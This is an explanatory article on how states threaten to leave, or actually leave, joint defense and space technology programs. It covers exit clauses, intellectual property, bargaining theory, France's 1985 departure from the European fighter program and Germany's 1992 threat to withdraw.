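# Withdrawal threats and exit from joint strategic technology programs

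## What joint technology programs are and how members leave them

A joint technology program is a project that two or more states fund, build or run together under a written agreement. States have made fighter aircraft, navigation satellites, a space station and atomic weapons this way, and some have left, or threatened to leave, before the work was done. France quit a five-nation European fighter program in 1985 and built its own aircraft, the Rafale. Russia, which had no other station in orbit, said in 2022 that it would leave the International Space Station, but in July 2026 it agreed to help run the station through 2030, as The Moscow Times reported in *Russia and U.S. Agree to Extend ISS Operations Through 2030* (2026).

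### Why states share programs

Countries usually join these programs to save money. Designing a fighter costs about the same whether an air force wants 100 aircraft or 500, so partners who agree on one design can split that cost, and the longer production run lowers the price of each aircraft. In 1998–99 Britain's Ministry of Defence spent £1.3 billion, 13 percent of its equipment budget, on 64 cooperative programs with 19 partner nations, according to the National Audit Office's *Maximising the benefits of defence equipment co-operation* (2001). British defense spending had fallen by nearly a quarter in real terms since 1989, while advanced research had become more expensive and national production runs shorter.

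Flight International, reporting on the same audit, put the saving at around a third of a participant's funding, but cautioned that collaboration can raise production costs. An inefficient joint project can still be worth joining. In a hypothetical case, a fighter would cost one state £9 billion to develop alone. Two equal partners who each save a third would pay £6 billion apiece, or £12 billion in total. Committees, duplicate test lines and national variants would account for the extra £3 billion, but each partner would still save £3 billion. If one partner left at the start, the other would have to pay at least £9 billion to develop the fighter alone, 50% more than it had budgeted.

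Partners also bring each other customers, since a state that helps pay for an aircraft will normally buy it and may help to sell it abroad. Italy, Japan and the United Kingdom signed the treaty for their shared fighter, the Global Combat Air Programme (GCAP), in December 2023. Its preamble, published in the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Convention on the Establishment of the Global Combat Air Programme* (2024), ties the project's economic and political success to exports. It also lists "national sovereignty and freedom of action" among the three states' goals. That goal is in some tension with the treaty itself, which none of them can amend without the other two. A member that came to find the program confining could cite the goal as its reason for leaving. All three have since ratified the treaty, Italy last, as Jennings reported in *Italy joins Japan, UK in ratifying GCAP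 treaty*.

Political ties are another reason to cooperate. The National Audit Office listed stronger security relationships among the benefits, along with armed forces that can operate together. Some projects are also too big for one country. The European Space Agency (ESA) describes its programs as aimed at goals that are difficult or out of reach for a single country.

Members contribute more than money. ESA accepts technology and industrial work as contributions. NASA and its Russian counterpart, Roscosmos, carry each other's crews to the space station without charge, a barter they have extended through 2030, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *Russia Agrees to ISS Operations, Seat-Swaps, Through 2030* (2026). Other members lend test ranges, staff or equipment. In return, each member gets the product, contracts for its firms, some of the knowledge and a say in the design.

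### Workshare and industrial return

Workshare is the portion of design and production that each member's industry receives. Governments care about it a great deal, because a parliament that votes money for a joint aircraft will want to know whose factories get the orders. ESA has turned the matter into a number, the return coefficient:

return coefficient = a state's share of the value of all contracts ÷ its share of all contributions

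If a state pays 10 percent of the contributions and its firms win 8 percent of the contract value, its coefficient is 0.8 and its minister has grounds to complain. ESA first weights contracts by their technological interest, which makes it harder to satisfy a state with routine work. The ideal coefficient is 1 for every state. According to ESA's *Industrial policy and geographical distribution*, the agency calculates the coefficient for each program and overall, sets minimum returns for each category of program, and judges the overall balance over set periods. Britain's coefficient was 0.99 at the end of 2024, according to the UK Space Agency.

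The rule complicates programs. ESA tells companies to consider their partners' nationality when they prepare a bid, and some of its invitations to tender admit only firms from named countries. It also audits companies to establish their nationality. In defense, the National Audit Office found that restrictive worksharing had often been necessary to reach agreement at all, but that it helped to make programs complex, which raised transaction costs and may have stopped promising ventures before they began. To address this, OCCAR, the armaments agency that France, Germany, Italy and the United Kingdom set up, adopted "global balancing", in which members balance work against payment across several programs instead of within each one. Critics of ESA's version of the rule want to abolish it. ESA's director general, Josef Aschbacher, has defended it as "a very fundamental rule" that the member states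 strongly support, according to European Spaceflight's *ESA Director General Reaffirms Geo-Return Policy as “Fundamental”*.

Each member's share of the work is harder to set when members contribute in kind. Janes (2023) reported that the GCAP ministers promised work in proportion to what each country contributes by "financial and technical means", which leaves them to argue about what a technical contribution is worth.

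Workshare matters at exit because it determines, years beforehand, what each state's firms will know how to do. A state leaves with an engine team if its firms designed the engine, but with only a panel factory if they made wing panels to someone else's drawings. A coefficient near 1 also weakens any later claim for a refund, since much of the state's money has already returned to its firms as orders.

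### Withdrawal, exclusion and dissolution

Withdrawal is a member's decision to leave. Exclusion is a decision by the other members to remove it or stop sharing with it, as the United States did to Britain in atomic work in 1946. In a dissolution the whole program ends, as the Franco-German fighter program did in June 2026. The distinction affects what members owe each other, because a government that chooses to leave can hardly complain of broken promises, while one that its partners shut out has a grievance and may seek compensation.

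The GCAP convention provides for withdrawal by one party and for dissolution by unanimous decision, but it has no article on expulsion. This protects members less than it may seem to, because a partner that wants another to leave can withhold information or refuse export licenses without changing the formal membership.

Membership can also be partial. About 80 percent of what members pay to ESA goes to optional programs, to which each state contributes according to its interest, so a government can stay out of one project and remain in the agency. Agreements can also be linked. In July 2014 Australia, the Netherlands, the United Kingdom and the United States signed a memorandum of understanding to test the F-35 fighter together (U.S. Department of State, *Joint Strike Fighter Program*, 2014). A state that quits the larger F-35 production memorandum of 2006 automatically leaves the testing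 one 90 days after its notice. The 2014 text contains no rule that a state quitting the testing memorandum also leaves the production one.

Unlike a notice of withdrawal, a threat to leave has no legal effect, and a minister who tells reporters that his country may leave can later deny it. Under the GCAP convention, a party that wishes to withdraw must first consult the others, then send written notice to Britain, which keeps the treaty. The notice period, the time between the formal notice and its taking effect, is 12 months unless the parties have arranged otherwise. Under the F-35 testing memorandum, a party gives written notice first, and consultation begins immediately while a 90-day notice period runs. Both procedures leave room to bargain, and under both a government can talk about leaving for years without starting the notice period.

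### What there is to divide

Under the F-35 testing memorandum, hardware that one state lends to another remains the lender's property, and the borrower must return it in good order or pay. If the members bought the equipment together, the U.S. Department of Defense may keep it or dispose of it after consulting the others. The members share the proceeds of any sale to an outsider in proportion to what each paid, but the memorandum provides for no such payment if the department keeps the equipment.

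Fixed sites such as launch pads, test ranges and laboratories remain under the law of the state where they are located, and everyone else has to negotiate for access. The GCAP convention places the organization's headquarters in the United Kingdom, so if Britain withdrew, Italy and Japan would have to either keep the headquarters in a country outside the program or amend the treaty.

When a member leaves, both sides can keep copies of designs and other intellectual property (IP), so the dispute is over permission to use them. Trained people are even harder to divide. The F-35 testing memorandum requires governments to make the staff they send to the joint test team aware of secrecy duties that continue after a withdrawal. A government can police the copying of documents, but it cannot easily police what an engineer has learned about which approaches failed.

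Members also get continuing access to such things as spare parts, software updates, an encrypted signal or a seat on the next launch. A member cannot take this access with it when it leaves, because the access exists only as long as a partner keeps providing it. Where a system needs such supply, a former member may own the machine outright and still depend on its former partners to use it.

Finally, members that leave rarely recover money they have already paid, and they may owe more. In Canadian parliamentary testimony published by openparliament.ca, a witness said that Canada had promised $550 million over the life of the F-35 program and that its partners had included that sum in their plans for development and tooling. He said withdrawal would not be "automatic or free". Canada would have to negotiate a payment, which he could not estimate but expected to be "not insignificant".

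### Background and foreground IP

Lawyers sort the knowledge in a joint program by where it came from. Background IP is knowledge that a partner brought in, and foreground IP is knowledge that the program created.

Suppose two states develop a patrol drone. One supplies a radar that its firms designed years earlier, the other supplies a camera, and a joint team writes software that merges the two pictures. The radar and camera are background, and the software is foreground. If the radar's owner leaves, both states still have the software and a right to use it, but the remaining state can do little with it without a license for the radar.

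The F-35 testing memorandum lets members use foreground information free of charge for "F-35 Purposes", which include future design, manufacture, operation and support of the aircraft. They may also use another government's background information free of charge for the test project itself. For the wider F-35 purposes, they may use background information only if the foreground information cannot be used without it. The government that supplied the background information decides, after consultation, whether this condition is met. If the background information belongs to a company, a member may also have to agree "fair and reasonable terms" with that company.

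The United States also has broader rights over the foreground than its partners do. Partners need written American consent to use foreground they did not generate themselves for other purposes, and to pass any foreground to an outside country. The United States may pass the foreground to outsiders without its partners' consent, subject to national disclosure rules. A partner could therefore leave with every test report it had received and still have no right to use the American ones to develop a rival fighter.

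### What exit clauses usually contain

An exit clause normally covers notice, committed costs, secrecy and IP. The 2014 memorandum deals with all four in about a page. Under its cost rules, a member that gives notice keeps paying its share until the 90 days are up. It also pays the cost of changing or canceling joint contracts because it left. But its total contribution, including cancellation costs, can never exceed the ceiling it accepted on joining. This cap makes joining safer and leaving cheaper, but the remaining members have to cover any excess. Suppose the ceiling is $100 million, the member has paid $80 million, and its exit adds $35 million in cancellation costs. It owes another $20 million, and the remaining members pay the other $15 million.

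When a member withdraws, every party keeps the information it had already received, under the same restrictions. The memorandum gives a former member no claim to anything produced later. Duties on secrecy, transfers to outsiders and liability continue after the withdrawal.

The GCAP convention is vaguer. A withdrawing party must meet its commitments up to the date it leaves, but the governments define those commitments in a separate arrangement, and the convention sets no ceiling on them. Obligations concerning outstanding costs, legal claims and the protection of classified information remain binding unless all the parties decide otherwise. The convention has no article on what a party that leaves may do with the designs.

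Neither text sends disputes between governments to a court. The F-35 partners ruled out any tribunal and agreed to settle disagreements "only by consultation", and the GCAP parties likewise rely on consultation. The F-35 memorandum also makes every member's responsibilities subject to the availability of funds, so a legislature that votes no money can hollow out a commitment without any notice of withdrawal. Clauses like these are probably best read as an opening position. How far a leaver can improve on it, or has to accept worse, depends on facts outside the text, and four questions bring most of them out:

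1. What was the outside option, meaning what would the member have had if it left? It might be a national system, another partnership or nothing at all, and a plan on paper is worth less than a prototype.
2. Who held the asset? Legal title, physical possession and the ability to operate a system can belong to three different governments.
3. What needed continuing supply? A drawing keeps its use for years after a partnership ends, while a fighter without spare parts or software support does not.
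4. What did leaving cost? The bill includes cancellation payments and lost contracts, and also the years without the capability while the leaver builds or buys a replacement.

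## The theory of threats to leave a joint project

What a member can gain by threatening to leave depends on what each side would lose if it left and on whether its partners believe it would leave. Economists have studied this problem since the 1950s, often in dealings between firms and their suppliers, and political scientists have applied their models to states.

### Exit, voice and loyalty

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman described two ways customers or members can push a declining organization to improve. They can leave, which he called exit, or stay and press for change, which he called voice. Exit is impersonal because a customer buys elsewhere and the firm finds out from its sales figures. Voice takes time and effort, and it works only if someone in charge listens. In a joint program, voice usually means arguing in the steering committee or refusing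 to sign the contract for the next phase.

The possibility of exit can strengthen voice, because managers have reason to listen to a member who might leave. It can also weaken voice when leaving is easy, because the people who care most about quality, and who would have complained the most, leave first. Hirschman's example was the Nigerian railway, which ran badly even though trucks competed with it for freight. The shippers most likely to complain had already switched to trucks. The railway's managers could count on public money to cover the lost revenue, and an organization in that position may be glad to see its critics leave.

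Loyalty, in Hirschman's sense, is an attachment that makes a member slower to leave than a comparison of advantages and disadvantages would justify. A loyal critic stays long enough to argue, and its eventual threat to leave can carry more weight, but partners can safely ignore a member they know will never leave.

Hirschman also noticed that leaving does not always free a member from the organization's failures. Parents who move a child to a private school still live among people educated in public schools. A state that quits an allied fighter program will likewise still depend on its allies' fighters in a war. This gives members a reason to stay and argue for a better aircraft even when they could buy another.

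Gehlbach's *A Formal Model of Exit and Voice* turns Hirschman's verbal argument into a game in which an organization's leaders can prevent a costly exit by changing policy. Voice is also costly, but it gives the member a share of the surplus from avoiding the exit. Suppose a state gets 20 from a program and could get 25 by leaving, while the other members would lose 15 if it left. They can keep it by giving up 5, which leaves them 10 better off than if it had left. If the state can only accept or refuse their offer, it will get only the 5. If it has a real say in policy, it may also get half of the remaining 10, so it would be worth giving up as much as 5 to acquire that say.

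### Hold-up

Before signing, a member can choose among partners and designs, but a few years later it may have spent money on a production line that fits only one aircraft. Oliver Williamson described this shift in *Markets and Hierarchies* (1975), noting that a buyer with many possible suppliers at the start may face only one when the contract comes up for renewal.

*Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process* (Klein, Crawford and Alchian, 1978) gives a numerical example of what economists call hold-up, in which one partner demands better terms after the other has made an investment that is worth little elsewhere. A printer installs a press for a publisher and charges $5,500 a day, which just covers $4,000 for the cost of the press and $1,500 for running it. The press would be worth only $1,000 a day if the printer moved it, and a second publisher would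 pay at most $3,500 a day to use it where it stands. Once the press is installed, the first publisher can claim financial difficulty and cut its payment to just over $3,500. The printer then loses money on its investment but has no better offer, and the publisher gains nearly $2,000 a day.

The printer can do the same to the publisher. Because a newspaper has to come out on time, the printer can claim a breakdown or unusual maintenance costs and ask for more money. Klein and colleagues point out that even a threat to remove the press in breach of contract is credible, because the publisher would suffer at once, whatever a court decided later. Governments often have no court to turn to, as is the case for the F-35 and GCAP partners.

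Hold-up transfers money from one partner to another, but it causes greater waste by deterring worthwhile investments. Suppose a member would have to spend 40 on a test facility that is useful only in the project, and that the joint value would then be 70. The investment would yield a net gain of 30. But the member expects its partner to insist on an even split of the 70 once the facility is built. The member would get back 35 and lose 5, so it declines to invest, and the partner loses the 35 it would have received. A binding promise of 60 percent of the proceeds, or 42, would solve the problem. So would an agreement to share the cost equally in advance, since each side would spend 20, receive 35 and gain 15.

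Firms can avoid hold-up by merging. Klein and colleagues use this to explain why newspapers generally own their presses, while book publishers, who can wait for a press in another city, generally do not. States that want to build an aircraft together are unlikely to merge, so they have to rely on contracts and the fear of losing future business. That fear is probably weaker among governments than among printers, because a country may start a new fighter only once in a generation.

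Partners who expect hold-up also protect themselves by keeping standby facilities that would otherwise not be worthwhile, or by avoiding investments that would lock them in. For a government, this might mean paying to keep a national engine maker in business while a joint engine is under development. This spending is a kind of insurance, though an auditor could also reasonably call it duplication.

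### Why ownership matters

No contract covers everything that can happen to an asset over 30 years. Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart (1986) defined ownership as residual control, the right to decide how an asset is used in any situation the contract doesn't cover. An owner can take the asset elsewhere or shut a partner out of it, so ownership largely determines which partner can hold the other up for better terms.

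Suppose the test facility could earn 20 outside the project for whichever party owned it, and that the partners split evenly whatever they gain by cooperating. Cooperation produces 70, which is 50 more than the owner could earn alone. The owner therefore gets 20 plus half of 50, or 45, and the other party gets 25. A member that spends 40 to build the facility comes out 5 ahead if it will own it. If its partner will own the same facility, the member loses 15 on the same spending.

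However, ownership cannot protect everybody, because when one party acquires residual control, the other loses it and has less reason to invest. Hart and John Moore (1990) extended the theory to many people and many assets. They concluded that assets that are useful only together should have one owner, because separate owners could hold each other up. On their assumptions, it is also never best to give more than one party a veto over the same asset. Joint programs do this constantly, which lets every member block the others. The governments have a good political reason, since few parliaments would pay for an aircraft that belonged entirely to another country.

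Residual control is also easy to overlook in a treaty because it concerns what the treaty leaves out. The GCAP convention, for example, has no provision on a departing member's use of the designs. Unless the governments settle that point in another document, whoever holds usable copies of the files will have strong practical influence over how the designs are used after a member leaves.

### How much an outside option is worth

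The even split of gains in the last example comes from John Nash, who in 1950 worked out how two rational bargainers would divide a joint value. In the simplest case, where money can pass freely between them, each gets what it would have without a deal, plus half of what the deal adds:

member's share = its own outside option + ½ × (joint value − both outside options)

Suppose a project is worth 100 and its two members have outside options worth 10 and 30. Cooperating adds 60, and splitting that equally leaves them with 40 and 60. If the first member raises its option to 30, cooperating adds only 40 and each member gets 50. The first member has gained 10 from an alternative it never used, so it would have been worth spending up to 10 to create it, even though the project is no more valuable than before. If the second member also raises its option by 20, to 50, the shares return to 40 and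 60, and both members have paid for alternatives that neither will use.

Binmore, Shaked and Sutton (1989), in *An outside option experiment*, objected to treating outside options this way. They modeled bargaining as a sequence of strategic moves and found that an outside option has no effect on the final deal unless a bargainer would actually take it. Suppose both members are equally patient and would split the 100 evenly if neither could leave. If one member has an alternative worth 30, its partner can ignore a threat to leave, because the member would be giving up 50 to get 30. If the alternative is worth 60, the partner has to offer 60 to keep the member, but no more.

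| Outside options | Nash split | Outside-option principle |
|---|---|---|
| 10 and 30 | 40 and 60 | 50 and 50 |
| 30 and 30 | 50 and 50 | 50 and 50 |
| 60 and 30 | 65 and 35 | 60 and 40 |
| 75 and 30 | no deal | no deal |

In the last row, the two options add up to 105, more than the project is worth, so the members do better apart. Binmore and colleagues found that the strategic prediction did well against the conventional one in a controlled laboratory game, but governments usually have to guess at each other's alternatives.

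The right model depends on what happens while the members argue. If talks might collapse against both sides' wishes, because a budget is about to lapse or an election is near, each side must consider the chance that it will end up with its outside option. Nash's formula fits better in that case, and even a mediocre alternative strengthens a member's position. The formula also fits a member that already benefits from its alternative during the dispute, for instance by flying a national aircraft while the joint one is late. But if the program continues under its old terms and ends only if a member chooses to leave, the principle of Binmore and colleagues fits better, and a mere plan for a second-rate national system should not persuade the other members to concede anything.

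The choice of model also affects the argument about ownership. The owner of the test facility could earn 20 elsewhere, less than the 35 it would get from an even split. If the outside-option principle holds, the partner can ignore the 20 and insist on the even split. The owner then loses 5, as it did when the facility had no other use, so owning the facility does not improve its payoff.

When neither member has a good enough alternative to make leaving a credible threat, patience matters more. In a model that Ariel Rubinstein published in 1982, two parties take turns making offers, and both lose from delay. When offers follow each other quickly, the shares depend on how fast each side's gains shrink with waiting. If one member's gains shrink by 5 percent a year and the other's by 10 percent, the more patient member gets two-thirds. A country whose old fighters are about to wear out may therefore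 do badly against a partner with newer ones, even if neither intends to leave.

### Credible threats and bluffs

Thomas Schelling, in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), looked at threats from the moment when they have failed. The partners have refused, and the member has to choose between doing what it said it would do and backing down. Its threat is credible only if carrying it out is then better for it than giving in:

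outside option − cost of leaving > value of staying on the partners' terms − cost of backing down

Suppose staying in a joint project on the partners' terms is worth 40 to a member. It has a national alternative worth 45, but cancellation payments and lost orders would cost it 10, so leaving is worth only 35 and a threat to leave is a bluff. Now suppose its prime minister has promised voters to leave unless the terms improve, and breaking that promise would do the government political damage equivalent to 8. Staying is now worth only 32, so the threat is credible even though the national alternative has not improved. Schelling pointed out that a negotiator can gain by giving up freedom of choice. The tactic is dangerous when both sides use it, because two governments that have each made it too hard to back down can lose a project that both wanted to keep.

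A bluff may still work, because partners rarely know how much the member would gain or lose by leaving. If they would lose 6 by conceding and 30 if the member left, they should concede whenever they think the chance of its leaving is above 20 percent. A member that is valuable enough to its partners can therefore win a concession even when they think it will probably stay.

Partners who doubt a member's threat to leave can look at what it spends on an alternative. James Fearon (1997), a political scientist, distinguished signals that tie a government's hands, such as a public promise, from signals that sink costs, such as building a prototype. A government that intends to leave will use the prototype, while a bluffer wastes most of the money, so partners can learn things from the spending that they can't learn from a speech. A prototype also gives the member a better alternative if it leaves.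 France left the European fighter program in 1985 and built its own aircraft, whereas Russia had no other station in orbit when it announced its withdrawal from the International Space Station.

Domestic politics can also produce threats that have little to do with the partners. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2026), in *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?*, note that some leaders talk of leaving to win favor with particular groups of voters. Concessions may do little to end such a threat, since it is aimed at those voters. They add that governments do not want a reputation for "crying wolf", since partners stop believing a state that threatens too often.

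Carrying out a threat to leave damages a state's reputation in a different way. *The Consequences of IO Withdrawal for Exiting States* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas 2025) argues that an international organization is useful partly because it constrains its members, so market analysts and other governments may see withdrawal as backing out of a commitment and trust the state less. The state's next threat will be easier to believe, but it may also have trouble finding partners.

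### How often states leave

Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas built a dataset of states' exits from international organizations. They drew mainly on news reports found through Factiva, along with the organizations' archives and other secondary sources. They counted 488 exits since 1914, across 198 countries and 534 organizations. About a fifth were suspensions, in which the other members shut a state out. The remaining 387 were withdrawals between 1914 and 2022. That is three or four a year worldwide, and the dataset shows no recent increase.

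States were more likely to withdraw from an organization when their policy preferences had moved away from those of the other members, and when their power was declining relative to others. The proposed explanation for the second pattern is that a declining state expects to bargain from a weaker position later, so it makes its threat now, while a rising state can wait. Populism and nationalism did not systematically predict withdrawals, and states were no more likely to leave organizations with tough enforcement than other organizations.

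Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas report that, by some calculations, governments do not carry out about 90 percent of their threats to withdraw. Not all of these threats are bluffs, because the figure includes threats that won a concession, as when the United States obtained lower costs from the Universal Postal Union and stayed. The figure therefore does not measure how often states leave after a refusal, which partners need to know when deciding whether to refuse.

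About half of the states that withdrew later returned to the same organization. Some came back because the organization had changed, others because their own politics had, and a few seem to have overestimated their leverage. Organizations usually survive a withdrawal. In *When do member state withdrawals lead to the death of international organizations?*, von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2024) are skeptical of any general link between withdrawals and an organization's death, although they note in a 2026 paper that the departure of founding members raises the risk.

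Phillip Lipscy, a political scientist, tested the importance of outside options more directly by comparing the World Bank with the International Monetary Fund (IMF). The two have similar members and voting rules, but an unhappy member of the World Bank has better alternatives, because countries have many sources of development finance and few sources of emergency loans in a currency crisis. In *Renegotiating the World Order* (2017), Lipscy reported that voting shares had adjusted more readily to shifts in economic power at the World Bank than at the IMF. *Between Crisis and Revival*, an article on withdrawal threats and exits in regional organizations, similarly links institutional change to outside opportunities and to the distribution of power and preferences among the members. The change often made the organization stronger.

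These findings apply only in part to joint technology programs. The dataset covers formal, treaty-based organizations with at least three member states, a secretariat and regular meetings, so it excludes a fighter program between two countries. A state that leaves a standards body or a commodity group has seldom spent billions on equipment that is useless elsewhere. Most organizations can survive the loss of one founder, but a program with three founding members may lose a third of its money and its only radar designer at once. The finding that states often return is probably the least transferable. A government can rejoin a commission after an election, but one that returns to an aircraft program after ten years will find the design finished and the work already assigned.

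### When a government is not one bargainer

All these models give each state a single set of payoffs, and critics object that no government has a single set. The air force may want the joint aircraft while the finance ministry wants to cancel it, and a national manufacturer may prefer a rival design that it would lead. If the defense minister threatens to leave, it isn't obvious whose gains and losses the model should include.

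In a 1988 article on what he called two-level games, Robert Putnam added domestic bargaining to the model of international negotiation. A negotiator has to reach a deal abroad that enough people at home will ratify. Suppose two governments are dividing 100 and would both accept 50. If one parliament will reject anything below 55, its minister can truthfully say that 50 is impossible and may get 55, in which case division at home has helped. But if the other parliament insists on 50, the two demands add up to 105 and there is no deal, even though both ministers wanted one.

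Another reply is that even a divided state can leave only through a formal act by whoever has authority to give notice. The formula should therefore use the payoffs of that person or coalition, including votes and office, and count the national interest only as far as they do. The models then still work as rough guides, but they are harder to apply because a cabinet's private calculations are less visible than a program's budget. This approach also leaves out actors who can damage a project without giving notice, such as a company that refuses to license its background IP or a legislature that withholds funds.

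The objection is strongest where governments change. *Exit from intergovernmental organizations*, a study of how domestic politics conditions withdrawal, notes that case studies explain particular withdrawals in depth but may not generalize, while large-sample studies have linked withdrawal to diverging preferences but have drawbacks of their own. A state's preferences can suddenly diverge from its partners' after an election and converge again after the next one. According to von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, most international organizations have a waiting period of six months to a year, during which a state can rescind its announcement of withdrawal. If an election falls within that period, the partners may do better to wait for the result than to make a concession.

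## France leaves the European fighter program, 1985

In July 1984 the defense ministers of Britain, France, West Germany, Italy and Spain met in Madrid and agreed to study a common fighter for the mid-1990s. They envisioned 800 to 1,000 aircraft at a cost of about $15 billion, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Five West European states to co-produce fighter plane* (1984). France left the program in August 1985.

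*Eurofighter Typhoon* (Ritchie, 2025), an official history for the Royal Air Force (RAF), gives the fullest account of the talks. It draws mainly on British records, so it shows French motives largely as France's opponents in the negotiation saw them. Britain, West Germany and Italy had already built the Tornado bomber together, and Britain and France had built the Jaguar. An earlier attempt at a joint fighter had collapsed in 1981, partly because France and the others could not agree on who would lead the project and whose engine the fighter would use. Michael Heseltine, who became Britain's defense secretary in January 1983, tried again because he expected a purely British fighter to cost 15 to 20 percent more than a shared one. West Germany insisted on including France.

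### What France wanted

The ministers argued mostly about weight. Heseltine's military advisers wanted an aircraft of about 10.5 tonnes empty, while France initially favored 8.5. The ministers settled on 9.5 in Madrid. Britain, West Germany, Italy and Spain expected the aircraft to gain a quarter of a tonne during development, but France treated 9.5 as a hard limit.

The ministers were using weight as a rough measure of how much equipment the aircraft would carry and how much it would cost, though Heseltine found it hard to believe that a quarter of a tonne could decide the matter. Weight also affected the choice of engine. The French engine maker Snecma proposed an engine with 81 kilonewtons of thrust, while Rolls-Royce and its German and Italian partners proposed one with 90. A light aircraft would therefore suit Snecma, whose M88 engine was already under development.

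France also wanted the aircraft for a different role. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *West Germany, Britain, and Italy to develop fighter plane for 1990s*, it already had an air-combat fighter, the Mirage 2000, and wanted a lighter ground-attack aircraft that it could export by the hundred. In the spring of 1985 French officials again asked for an aircraft that could fly from the carrier Foch, whose catapult, deck and lifts could not handle a heavy one. The other four countries replied that the French navy had never signed the common requirement.

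Finally, France wanted to lead the project, and asked for a design office in Paris and a French technical director. The Christian Science Monitor reported that France wanted up to 46 percent of the project. In Ritchie's account, the French defense minister, Charles Hernu, had seemed to accept 24.5 percent each for Britain, France and West Germany, but a French official reopened the question in July 1985. The 46 percent figure may have been an opening bid.

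### The Rafale as an outside option

France could press these demands because Dassault, its main fighter manufacturer, was already building a demonstrator, the ACX, which became the Rafale. Britain had a demonstrator too, the EAP, but could not easily afford to turn it into a national fighter. Ritchie judges that only France had a realistic national alternative. France was also under less time pressure, because delay gave Dassault more time to sell Mirages without a European competitor.

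Dassault acted as though it had an alternative to the joint program. It refused to discuss technical details with the other manufacturers, and in February 1985 it offered the governments its own design while the other four companies offered a joint one. Dassault said French rules forbade it to share information until the governments had committed to a project led by Dassault. Neither Heseltine nor his German counterpart, Manfred Wörner, believed this explanation.

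The other four companies, however, had created their own alternative by working without Dassault. In June 1985 their chief executives told the defense ministers that they had agreed on a design and how to manage it, and advised them to continue without France if necessary. They added that the technical quarrel hid a dispute over leadership, which engineers could not settle.

Chancellor Helmut Kohl valued West Germany's ties with France highly and might have refused to go on without France. Wörner therefore kept proposing compromises. By late July he and Heseltine were privately ready to accept 89 kN of thrust, and France had moved up to 86 or 87. But France had barely moved on the rest of the design and still claimed the right to lead the program.

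### Turin, and Spain's choice

The five countries' armaments directors met in Turin on August 1, 1985, and talked into the early hours of August 2. Britain, West Germany and Italy then signed an agreement to go ahead with a 9.75-tonne aircraft with 90 kN engines and a 50-square-meter wing. Britain and West Germany each took 38 percent of the work, and Italy took 24 percent. The three countries left the program open to France and Spain.

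Spain's delegate had no authority to commit his government that night. Within a day, Margaret Thatcher, two of her ministers and British Aerospace had contacted the Spanish. The Spanish air force preferred the heavier aircraft to the Rafale, and on September 12 Spain signed. The four countries later divided development, with Britain and West Germany each taking 33 percent, Italy 21 percent and Spain 13 percent, according to the German parliament.

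France approached Spain about the Rafale in 1987 and again in 1988, as the Spanish government was hesitating over the cost of Eurofighter development. The partners responded with a side letter on Spain's concerns and with promises of investment from British firms. Rolls-Royce helped set up an engine company in Spain, and Spain stayed in the program. The French offer probably helped Spain get these terms, although Ritchie reports that the Spanish cabinet was unlikely to accept it.

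### What France took and what it left

France had no exit clause to satisfy in 1985 because the remaining partners did not sign their first memorandum of understanding until October 1986. It could decline to sign without giving notice or making cancellation payments. The partners also had little joint property to divide, since Dassault had shared almost nothing. Dassault kept its design, its engine supplier and its Mirage customers.

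By leaving, France mostly gave up future benefits. It lost the orders of four other air forces, which would have spread the cost of development, and a closer connection to Rolls-Royce's engine technology. The other four countries lost a partner with customers around the world.

In October 1985 President François Mitterrand wrote to Thatcher proposing that each side's industry take part in the other's fighter. In November he told reporters that France was ready to join after all, according to the Los Angeles Times' *France, in Reversal, Will Join Project on Europe Warplane*. Heseltine and Wörner asked for specific proposals but got only general ones. They suspected that readmitting France would cause more delay, and the new French government let the idea drop after the 1986 elections. In June 1987 Prime Minister Jacques Chirac announced a final decision to build the Rafale alone, a $30 billion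 project with the aircraft due to enter service by 1996, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1987).

### How the two aircraft turned out

| | Rafale | Eurofighter |
|---|---|---|
| First flight of demonstrator | July 1986 | August 1986 (EAP) |
| Original target for service | 1996 | 1996 |
| Entered service | May 2001 | August 2003 |
| Built by 2026 | 316 | 611 |
| Ordered by 2026 | 647 | more than 750 |

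Working alone did not keep France on schedule. Both aircraft were years late, though France finished first. The Rafale won no export order until Egypt bought it in 2015, but foreign customers now account for more than half of all its orders, compared with about a quarter for the Eurofighter. The Eurofighter's newest customer, Türkiye, will be the tenth country to fly it, according to Eurofighter (2025).

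Leaving almost certainly made developing a fighter more expensive for France. In 1988 Britain's defense ministry put its share of Eurofighter development at £1.8 billion and the cost of developing a British fighter, the P120, at £2.75 billion. Since Britain had a third of the joint work, the whole program would have cost about £5.4 billion to develop, twice as much as the P120. A state with the 24.5 percent share once offered to France would still have paid only about £1.3 billion, less than half the P120 estimate. These figures are only a rough guide to the French case, and the P120 estimate was for an aircraft that was never built. But Ritchie also concludes that France paid far more than it had expected.

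Two things reduce that loss. French firms did nearly all the work on the Rafale, so most of the money stayed in France. And if the common fighter had been too heavy for French carriers, staying in the program would also have meant paying for another aircraft for the navy. The evidence on production costs is thinner. In July 1992 a British minister told Parliament that the Rafale would be no cheaper than the Eurofighter and would not meet the RAF's needs, according to Hansard (1992), but he was defending the Eurofighter.

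The claim that France gained autonomy is better supported. France got a fighter that could deliver its own nuclear weapons, with a version for its carriers, and it chose the equipment itself. By contrast, the Eurofighter partners argued over their radar from 1986 to 1990, with West Germany opposing the other three for much of that time. Still, France never treated independence as an end in itself. It spent several years looking unsuccessfully for partners who would accept its terms. A dispute over leadership also helped end its next joint fighter program, with Germany, in 2026.

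### Germany's threat to leave, 1992

After France left, West Germany soon became a reluctant partner. In late 1987 Wörner warned the other partners that he could not count on his government's support for development, and they made industry cut its maximum prices. Germany made a more serious threat in the summer of 1992, when the Cold War had ended and the cost of unification was rising. Volker Rühe, the new defense minister, said that Germany would not take part in production. *Germany Pulls Out of Fighter Project* (Los Angeles Times, 1992) gave cost and the changed security situation as the reasons.

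The agreement made leaving slow but did not impose a large fine. Bellamy reports in *Germany 'may opt for EFA after all'* that Germany would have had to spend three months in talks, then give three months' formal notice, and would still have owed its agreed share of development. In the Bundestag, opponents of the aircraft asked about a press report that a senior defense official had spoken of a "legal grey zone" in which leaving after development might also be expensive. The government denied this. It replied in a paper of the Deutscher Bundestag that it had committed itself only to development, and that even during that phase it could leave one main contract after nine months and another after ten.

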